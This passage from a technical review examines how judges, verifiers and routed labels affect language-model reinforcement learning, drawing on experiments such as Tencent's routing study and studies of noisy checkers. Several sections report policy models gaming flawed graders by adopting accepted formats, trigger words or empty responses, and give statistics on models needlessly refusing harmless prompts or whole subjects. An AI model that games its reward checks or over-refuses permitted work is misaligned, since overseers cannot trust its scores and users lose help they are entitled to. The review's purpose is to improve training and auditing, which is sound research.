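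### The Tencent comparison

Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model they had built from Llama 2 13B. One copy learned from the general judge's labels, and the other from the routed labels with the 1,000 red-team prompts added. All other training settings were the same.

About 20 outside annotators then assessed responses to 240 Chinese prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories, without knowing which model had written which response. They compared each trained model's response with the starting model's and marked every response as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A satisfactory response had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

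| Model | Satisfactory responses | Share | Win ratio against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 151 | 62.92% | – |
| General judge, early in training | 150 | 62.50% | 51.45% |
| General judge, middle | 140 | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| General judge, late | 131 | 54.58% | 54.37% |
| Routed labels, middle | 156 | 65.00% | 56.87% |

The win ratios appear to count a tie as half a win. Midway through training, both models beat the starting model about equally often, but the model trained with the general judge satisfied the annotators on 11 fewer prompts than it had before training.

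### Winning more comparisons with fewer satisfactory responses

A trained model can beat the starting model in comparisons without giving more satisfactory responses, because the starting model's responses may already be good enough. When the annotators asked about Molly's haircut, the starting model gave the correct total of $28.75. Both trained models gave the same total and also explained the tip, so they won the comparison, although all three responses were satisfactory. On open questions, the model trained with the general judge had a win ratio of 85%, but it and the starting model each gave 19 satisfactory responses out of 20.

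Extra detail also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. One prompt asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, and the starting model gave only that line. The model trained with the general judge recited much more of the poem and described it inaccurately, which made the response unsatisfactory. The routed model added a short note on the source and meaning, and its response passed.

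If a model improved the style of 50 responses that were already satisfactory and introduced serious errors into 10 others, it could win 50 comparisons and lose 10 while giving 10 fewer satisfactory responses. Something similar happened with classification prompts, where the model trained on the general judge's labels had a win ratio of 57.5% but gave 13 satisfactory responses, compared with 16 for the starting model.

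### How strong the human evidence is

The routed model beat the starting model by only five prompts, which could easily be chance. If the two models' marks had differed on only five prompts, all in favour of routing, chance would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. The routed model did worse in some categories, so the marks must have differed on more than five prompts, which makes a five-prompt gap more likely to arise by chance.

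Multiple choice accounts for three of the five prompts and safety for the other two. Gains and losses in the remaining ten categories cancel out. This fits the idea that routing helps where the developer applies it, but each category has only 20 prompts, so one prompt changes a category's score by 5 points. Mathematics also had its own route, yet each of the three models gave only 5 satisfactory responses out of 20 in that category.

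The 16-prompt gap between the two trained models is more convincing. The routed model did better in ten categories and equally well in the other two, code and mathematics. But 11 of those 16 prompts are there because the general judge's model got worse, not because routing improved anything. The paper also reports only one training run of each kind, and two runs with the same labels can produce different results.

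### Benchmarks and longer training

Li and colleagues also tracked the average score on four standard tests: C-Eval and MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for code. The starting model averaged 47.26. After 360 training steps, the model trained on the general judge's labels had fallen to 39.42, while the model trained on routed labels was almost unchanged at 47.31.

Both models declined when training continued, which Li and colleagues attribute to over-optimising the reward. Stopping early would have avoided most of the decline. The best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the general judge's run averaged 47.05, close to the routed run's best of 47.51. But the general judge's early checkpoint barely beat the starting model in human comparisons.

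The models' results in individual subjects don't match the improvements in the labels. Routing made the mathematics labels far more accurate, yet the model trained on routed labels did not improve on GSM8K, while the model trained on the general judge's labels improved somewhat. HumanEval scores were steadier in the routed run until about step 480, although code had no route of its own. Li and colleagues conclude that better labels may help keep a model's performance stable without directly improving a particular ability.

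They also noticed that in the routed run, rewards for mathematics and multiple choice rose more slowly than for other categories. They guess that the reward model had become better at recognising correct answers, so the policy model could no longer raise its score so easily. That would explain the stability, but it also means that a rising reward is a poor sign of progress, because in the general judge's run rewards rose in every category while the benchmark scores fell.

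### The effect of the safety pairs

Li and colleagues trained a third model on the routed labels without the red-team pairs, to separate the effect of those pairs. They measured toxicity by running a classifier on responses to 6,500 ToxiGen prompts about minority groups. The classifier flagged 1.84% of the starting model's responses as toxic.

| Training labels | Best benchmark average | Lowest toxicity |
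|---|---|---|
| General judge | 47.05 | 0.61% |
| Routed, without red-team pairs | 47.80 | 0.61% |
| Routed, with red-team pairs | 47.51 | 0.31% |

The red-team pairs halved the lowest toxicity rate, from about 40 toxic responses to 20. They also lowered the best benchmark average by 0.29 points, which Li and colleagues interpret as a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the drop is too small to be strong evidence of that. Each row also combines the highest average from any checkpoint with the lowest toxicity from any checkpoint, so there may be no single model with both.

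The routed run's small benchmark advantage didn't come from its extra prompts, because the third model, trained without them, had a higher average. The human evaluation did not include the third model, so it's unclear whether the extra prompts explain the routed run's results there.

### Meta's models with and without task-specific judges

Xu and colleagues compared their task-specific judges with a more conventional setup on Llama 3 70B. The conventional run used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored every prompt with one reward model trained on all the preference data. Both runs in the table started from the same model and lasted 600 steps. "No examples" means the test prompt contained only the task, and "four examples" means it also contained four solved tasks.

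| Test | Starting model | One merged reward model | Task-specific judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (code), no examples | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| HumanEval (code), no examples | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.76 |
| MBPP, four examples | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MATH | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

A score of 0.006 on HumanEval is one problem out of 164. With four examples, the model solved about as many problems as the other model, so it had not forgotten how to program. It had probably stopped presenting its code in a form that the test could run. The starting model scored 0.15 on HumanEval without examples and 0.70 with them, which also suggests that presentation matters a great deal. This failure is still serious for users, who rarely include four solved examples in a request.

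Besides different judges, the task-specific run had separate reward models, a different algorithm called CRPG and different settings for each task. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the CRPG run with all the judges removed and everything else unchanged. Scores on the coding tests without examples began to fall sharply after about 180 steps, much as they had with PPO. Scores on MATH, GSM8K and the coding tests with four examples still rose, but by less than with the judges.

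This is good evidence that the judges prevented the collapse. The program that runs code against tests is the most likely reason, though removing every judge at once doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Harmful responses and needless refusals

Models trained with the same judges can differ greatly in safety behaviour, depending on how the training algorithm uses the judges' verdicts. Xu and colleagues tested three algorithms. CRPG adjusts the policy model according to each response's reward, CRRAFT trains it only on the best response that passes every judge, and CODPO trains it on pairs of passing and failing responses.

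| Model | Harmful responses to adversarial prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3% | 16% |
| PPO, one merged reward model | 3% | 12% |
| CRPG | 5% | 4% |
| CRRAFT | 2% | 12% |
| CODPO | 1% | 24% |

The harmless prompts in this test looked risky. For every 1,000 prompts of each kind, CODPO would give 40 fewer harmful responses than CRPG but refuse 200 more harmless requests. A developer would prefer CODPO only if preventing one harmful response mattered more than avoiding five needless refusals.

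CRRAFT gave fewer harmful responses than PPO and refused no more often, so the trade-off between avoiding harm and avoiding refusals isn't absolute. Xu and colleagues write that CRPG and CRRAFT outperform PPO on every benchmark, but CRPG gave more harmful responses than PPO. The classifiers used for these measurements were similar to the judges used in training, so they could miss some of the same harmful responses.

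### Changing only the judge

Newer experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the choice of judge. *Where and What to Reward?* trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same prompts, half mathematics and half chat. A reward model scored the chat responses in both runs. The same reward model also scored the mathematics responses in one run, while a rule-based checker scored them in the other.

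| Test | Before training | Reward model for everything | Checker for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 7.7 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 38.7 | 44.3 | 42.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 4.3 | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 |

Routing raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points, or 12 problems out of 500, and lowered the OlympiadBench score by 1.8. Most of the improvement in mathematics came without the checker. The researchers suggest that a strong reward model may itself have learned to recognise correct reasoning. This would also explain why the Tencent results were so different, since gpt-3.5-turbo was little better than guessing on mathematics pairs.

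Scaling down the reward model's scores to match the checker's could have weakened the influence of the chat prompts, so the checker itself may not have caused the 7.5-point loss on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard, the other chat test, shows almost no difference.

The order of training also affected the results. When the researchers trained first on mathematics with the checker and then on chat with the reward model, the MATH500 score rose to 83.2 and the Arena-Hard score to 80.3, although AlpacaEval reached only 48.8. This took twice as much training as the mixed runs, so the gains may not be due entirely to the order.

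*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for including checked answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially scored 47.4 on MATH500 and 27.8 on Arena-Hard. Training it only on chat with a reward model raised Arena-Hard to 50.4 but lowered MATH500 to 35.0. Training it on both mathematics and chat, with a checker for mathematics and the reward model for chat, raised MATH500 to 57.3 and Arena-Hard to 57.1.

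That experiment changes the prompts along with the judge, so some of the benefit may come from training on mathematics prompts rather than from the judge. Chat training also doesn't always harm mathematics performance. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on chat alone raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 79.2. The starting models may explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen3-4B-Base had not.

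### Routed labels for stored pairs

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report the newer experiment most like Tencent's. They used direct preference optimisation to train copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on stored pairs. For one set of pairs, the reward model ArmoRM chose the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. For the other, a language model first decided whether the prompt called for checking facts, compliance with exact instructions, or both. The pipeline then added the results of those checks to ArmoRM's score.

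| Test | Before training | ArmoRM alone | ArmoRM with routed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |

As at Tencent, training with the general judge made the model less accurate on factual questions, and routing prevented this. Routing also clearly improved instruction following, one of the two things the added checks were designed to assess. It helped less consistently when the researchers used existing responses from other models, improving four of seven test scores and lowering three.

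On one set of chat pairs, the judging system was right 66.4% of the time when it chose the routing itself and 79.5% when the researchers always selected the fact check. Better routing might therefore have produced better training labels, although the researchers didn't train a model to test this.

### When hand-assigned judges do worse

Assigning a plausible judge to each task doesn't guarantee a better model. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. In one setup, they assigned the judges by hand, using exact answers for mathematics, tests for code, a combination of two scores for translation and a reward model for chat. In another, an agent built on GPT-5 chose a judge for each prompt, and could download a reward model or write a checking program if it had no suitable judge. The table gives average test scores.

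| Judge | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.81 | 29.12 |
| Best of four smaller general judges | 34.05 | 39.07 |
| GPT-5 as a general judge | 39.89 | 45.85 |
| Judges assigned by hand | 33.56 | 44.40 |
| Judges chosen by the agent | 41.73 | 47.16 |

Training with the hand-assigned judges gave worse results than training with GPT-5 alone for both models, and left Llama worse than before training. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 60.50 to 42.38, even though its mathematics reward depended on the correct answer. Qwen's score rose from 31.99 to 95.30 with the same reward, so Llama's drop may have come from how the rewards interacted during its training. Feng and colleagues found that the agent's programs included extra test cases and stricter checks of mathematical formatting, which may be why the agent did better than the hand-assigned judges.

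The choice of judge for each prompt also mattered. When the researchers let the agent build its judges but picked among them at random, performance fell on almost every test.

Some of the failures with general judges were again formatting errors. With three of the smaller judges, Qwen's GSM8K score fell to zero because the model put its answers in a box instead of after the four hash signs the prompt required. Its scores rose considerably on another mathematics test, where a box was the correct format. A checker that looks for the required format would have given those GSM8K answers no reward during training, which would have discouraged the model from using a box there.

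GPT-5 also graded the chat responses and contributed to the translation scores. This may have favoured the models trained with GPT-5 as their judge, which did best on chat in both cases.

### What routing costs

Routing raised Li and colleagues' labelling cost from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per prompt, which added only about ¥555 for 18,500 prompts. These figures cover labelling with gpt-3.5-turbo. They exclude the cost of using GPT-4 to find harmful responses and of obtaining correct answers where a dataset has none.

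The paper's estimate of the cost of human labelling is inconsistent. It gives ¥6.3 per pair and about ¥150 per prompt, but the 36 pairs for each prompt would cost ¥226.80 at ¥6.3 each. Even so, human labels would cost more than 400 times as much as routed ones.

Routing can also save money when it replaces an expensive general judge. When GPT-5 judged every response, Feng and colleagues used about 120 million tokens (the units of text that a provider charges for) and 288 hours of GPU time to train one model. With the agent, they used 23.7 million tokens and 72 hours, because GPT-5 only chose or built the judges, and smaller models and programs did the scoring.

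## How much labelling error can training absorb?

Training can still work when 20% or even 40% of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random. Far fewer errors can do serious damage if they follow a pattern the policy model can learn. In one experiment, a judge rejected eleven correct answers among 750 training questions, and the trained model then refused nearly every new question of that kind.

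### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose each label is right with probability a, and the errors have nothing to do with the content of the prompt or the responses. A right label pushes the model one unit in the useful direction and a wrong label pushes it one unit back, so the average push is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

Labels that are always right give 1, and guesses give 0. The accuracies that Li and colleagues measured give these values.

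| Category | General judge | Routed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | −0.04 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Others | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The −0.04 is within the range expected from guessing, so it doesn't mean that the general judge favoured wrong letters.

More labels can make up for low accuracy, but the number needed grows quickly as accuracy falls. At 80% accuracy, the majority of nine independent labels is right 98% of the time. At 55.55%, the general judge's accuracy in mathematics, it takes about 340 labels to do as well.

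The formula describes the start of reward model training, when both responses have about the same score. The push then shrinks as the better response's score rises above the other's, and reaches zero when the gap matches the labels' accuracy (about 1.5 points for 82%). The better response still ranks first as long as a is above 50%.

### The same calculation for pass-or-fail judges

For a judge that marks single responses, the signal is how much more often a right response passes than a wrong one:

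J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

For the two judges compared earlier on MATH-500, J is about 0.90 (1 − 0 − 0.104) for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 (1 − 0.336 − 0.162) for the model-based verifier. If both error rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p, which equals 2a − 1 for labels that are right with probability a = 1 − p.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how J affects GRPO training. In its theoretical model, wrong responses gradually disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the policy model drifts without improving. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy model learns but not the final result.

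Even a low rate of false rejection slows the last part of training. Once nearly all responses are correct, most of those the judge rejects are false rejections. The share of wrong responses then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time.

In practice, training stops before the model has caught up. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, the model scored 20.8 without errors. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Two checkers with the same J can therefore affect training differently.

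More computing may not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K with injected errors remained less accurate even with many more sampled responses per prompt. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can also prevent extra training steps alone from closing the gap. Gupta and Joshi note that training under this penalty settles at a point that depends on J.

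### Experiments with random errors

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

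How the errors are arranged matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and reversed 10% of the test results in four ways.

| What the researchers reversed together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% |
| All results for all responses to a prompt | 89.1% |
| One test's results for all responses to a prompt | 89.3% |
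| All results for one response | 86.4% |
| Single test results | 85.4% |

If errors reverse all the labels for a prompt together, the comparison between its responses is either correct or exactly reversed, so an error rate of p multiplies the average update by 1 − 2p. At an error rate of 10%, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Reversing the labels of individual responses also scrambles which responses beat which. The last three rows rest on two training runs each, so the differences between them are uncertain.

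Plesner and colleagues also raised the error rate while reversing whole prompts. The average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's at error rates up to 20%, fell by 2 points at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40% and above. The margins of error are wide, and at 20% they run from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Most of this evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. High scores after noisy training may therefore partly reflect what the model knew beforehand.

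### Errors in stored preference pairs

Preference pairs show a similar pattern. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points when fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were wrong. Training still improved the model at an error rate of 45% but made it worse at 50%.

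By this measure, the 18% and 20% error rates on Tencent's two answer-based routes are in the mild range, and the general judge's 44% error rate in mathematics is in the steep range. However, these thresholds come from artificial errors, which differ from the mistakes made by a judge that prefers detailed responses.

That study found that three types of error did similar harm, but *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a case where the type mattered. The researchers reversed labels according to length, so that shorter responses tended to win. When they reversed 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO, a method designed to tolerate wrong labels, predicted held-out preferences less well than ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO).

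If the error rate ε is known and the errors are random, a developer can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the stored label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

The divisor is 2a − 1 again. With 18% of labels wrong, the formula multiplies the first loss by 1.28 and subtracts 0.28 times the second. With 44.45% wrong, the multipliers are 5 and 4, so the result is a small difference between two large numbers and depends heavily on chance. At 50%, the divisor is zero and the formula is undefined.

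*Noise-corrected GRPO* applies a similar idea to rewards during training, after estimating how often they are reversed. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics, but point out that nobody has tested the method on errors that a policy model can exploit.

Newer methods estimate which pairs are mislabelled. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reversed 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback. Its method gave the reversed pairs an average 47% chance of being mislabelled, and the other pairs 20%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used its method to train models with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed. These models won 53% to 55% of comparisons against models trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

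This doesn't mean that wrong labels help. Some of the original labels were probably wrong already, since an independent reward model in the *PLC-DPO* study disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in UltraFeedback. A method that discounts doubtful labels may therefore have an advantage even before anyone adds errors.

### Errors that the policy model can learn

Labelling errors are random if responses that are equally right or wrong are equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever the prompt or wording, and systematic if they depend on some property, such as the format of the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B.

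| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, usually with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning; the model drops the format |
| Rejects right answers written in English | A long delay; the model finds a way round the language check |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
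| Accepts any response containing a chosen word | Improvement stops early or performance collapses, depending on the word |

A model can earn a reward without solving the problem if the checker accepts wrong answers, but not if the checker's only error is rejecting some right ones. By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer, so the model had little left to learn from.

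The effect of a chosen word depended on what usually came with it. One word tended to appear with sound reasoning, and the model trained with it still solved 64.3% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for the clean run. Another word came with a way of answering that mostly failed. Training reinforced that whole approach, and the model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems.

Training can go worse even when the checker makes fewer mistakes at the start. Egashira and colleagues saw this when they narrowed the tolerance so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The model probably learned to aim too high or too low.

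Using a correct checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to keep improvement from stopping early, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

Similar failures occur with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted some responses with no useful content, and in 5 of 10 training runs the policy model collapsed into producing them. They also cite a comparison in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Models can improve even with 40% of rewards randomly reversed, so the kind of error evidently matters more than the number of errors.

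Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy model doesn't learn to exploit them. The unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) let some faulty programs pass. This raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the share of undeserved reward did not grow over 800 steps. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. Gupta and Joshi also report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem.

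Wrong reference answers are more harmful if they match the policy model's own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model's wrong answers as references. Doing this for 10% of the problems lowered the average score across five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and doing it for all of them lowered it by 9.8. A statistical correction failed even with the true error rate, and only rechecking the references helped. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise relates the influence of a wrong reference to the current policy model.

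### Cheap graders that train well

Training with inexpensive judges can still produce good models. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with a list of criteria for a good response. They chose 12 of 52 candidate language models as graders and used three expensive frontier models to score the results.

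With Gemma 4 26B as the grader, the trained model scored on average 1.0 point out of 100 below the best result with any grader. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model. Choosing the cheapest grader that passed an accuracy threshold widened the average gap to 2.7 points, and to 6.2 on the full set of medical questions.

Agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict which grader would work best. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 (0.76), a measure that combines precision and recall. Training with Gemma as the grader gave one of the best results, but when Qwen3 8B graded a copy of itself, the copy ended up worse than before training.

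Plesner and colleagues never trained a model with the three frontier judges, so they can't rule out that those judges would have done better. They measured the graders' agreement on a fixed set of responses and did not specifically test whether the policy models exploited the graders' biases.

### Blind spots that the trained model inherits

An average score can also hide a serious loss. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, over 814 runs, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

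One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted too many wrong answers at its normal setting, so the researchers made it stricter. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name 187 other capitals of this kind, but afterwards it refused to give 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of those it had refused, so training had not erased the knowledge.

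To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of questions about unseen capitals when they rejected none of the 12 answers, 85% when they rejected four, and 97% when they rejected all of them. When they started from a more lenient set of verdicts, changing those on the same 12 answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

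The usual measurements did not show the loss. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same rate. The judges only changed which questions the models refused. Taking a vote among five judges didn't help either, because they rejected the same answers.

When grading errors had no pattern, their effect did not spread to new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After the model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new ones. The model had memorised individual answers and had not learned a rule it could apply to other questions.

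The two studies are compatible. Plesner and colleagues compared average scores, which might barely change if a model stopped answering one narrow kind of question. Their graders also marked several criteria per response, so some errors could cancel out, and GRPO removes any strictness that affects all responses to a prompt equally. Yue and Vance's models could always answer "I don't know" for a fixed reward, so when the grader rejected one kind of answer, refusing became the better choice.

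### Which errors on the three routes are random?

Few of the typical errors on the three routes are purely random.

| Route | Error | Type | Likely effect on the policy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The extractor misses an unusual layout | Systematic | It learns the layout that the extractor can read |
| Multiple choice | A lucky guess passes | Random, if the options are shuffled | It learns more slowly |
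| Mathematics | The checker rejects an equivalent answer | Systematic | It learns the accepted notation |
| Mathematics | The verifier accepts near misses or empty answers | Systematic | It may produce more of them |
| Mathematics | The reference answer is wrong | Random or systematic, depending on who wrote it | It memorises single answers or repeats a common mistake |
| Safety | The judge passes harmful help that follows a refusal | Systematic | It may produce more of it |
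| Safety | The judge rejects harmless answers on a sensitive subject | Systematic | It may refuse the whole subject |
| Safety | The verdict changes when the judge runs again | Mostly random | It learns more slowly |

False rejections are usually the milder error in mathematics, because the model can often learn to write its answer differently. Rewriting doesn't help if the checker can't read any answer of a certain type, such as a matrix. On the safety route, the model can always refuse, much as it could always answer "I don't know" in Yue and Vance's experiments. A judge that rejects harmless medical answers could therefore teach the model to avoid medicine. This hasn't been tested. Yue and Vance tried a refusal task, but the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories.

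### Why an audit goes out of date

An audit measures the judge on the responses the policy model gives at the time of the audit. Suppose a judge always accepts wrong responses with a certain feature and accepts 1% of other wrong responses. If 2% of wrong responses have the feature, the false acceptance rate is 3%. If training raises that share to 50%, the rate rises to 50.5%, although the judge hasn't changed. With a false rejection rate of 10%, J falls from 0.87 to about 0.4. At a share of 95%, J is below zero.

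Error rates can also change because responses improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Error rates don't always change during training, as the study of leaky unit tests shows, and there is less evidence that they do for checkers with reference answers.

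Stored preference labels don't change during training, but the reward model trained on them has to score responses that the original judge never labelled.

### What an audit should report

Accuracy alone is not enough to assess a judge. If 200 of every 1,000 responses were harmful, the 88% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for their safety judge could mean a J anywhere from 0.40 to 0.85.

A more useful audit would report the following for each route:

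- The number of right and wrong responses in the sample, with a margin of error for each rate. If 90% of 500 responses are right, only 50 are wrong. A judge that accepts 2 of those has a measured false acceptance rate of 4%, but the true rate could be anything from 0.5% to 14%. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 370 wrong responses, so auditors should sample right and wrong responses separately.
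- Both error rates, broken down by kind of prompt. A random sample of 100 training questions would include only one or two of the 12 answers that mattered in Yue and Vance's experiment. They suggest checking answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and looking for kinds of question on which the judge rejects most of them.
- Ties and missing verdicts. If a share t of the pairs has no label, the average signal per pair is (1 − t)(2a − 1). In the earlier example with four right responses out of nine, the 10 ties reduce the signal from 0.64 to 0.47.
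- Agreement when the judge repeats a case, and when someone changes the order or wording. This helps to separate random variation from errors that recur every time.
- The judge's version, instruction and settings.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of performance alongside the reward. Measuring the error rates partway through is also worthwhile, because Egashira and colleagues' checker went from useful to almost useless in about 50 steps. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted measure stalls or falls, the developer should stop training and have people label a new sample.
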